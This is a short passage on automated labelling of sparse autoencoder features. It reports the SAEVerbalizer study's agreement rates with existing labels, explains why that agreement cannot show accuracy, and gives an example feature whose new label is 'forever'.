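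*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for this task on up to 48,000 features with existing labels. On features it hadn't seen, the best version agreed with the existing label 52% to 56% of the time in broad samples, and 80.5% of the time in a set of features that the SAE's training had prioritised. Since the existing labels came from top examples, agreement can't show that the new labels are more accurate, and the model may have learned the old labels' mistakes. In a few selected cases, the new label does look better. For one feature, the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model's label was "forever". The researchers compared the two labels by checking the feature's top examples, where the most active word was always "forever".
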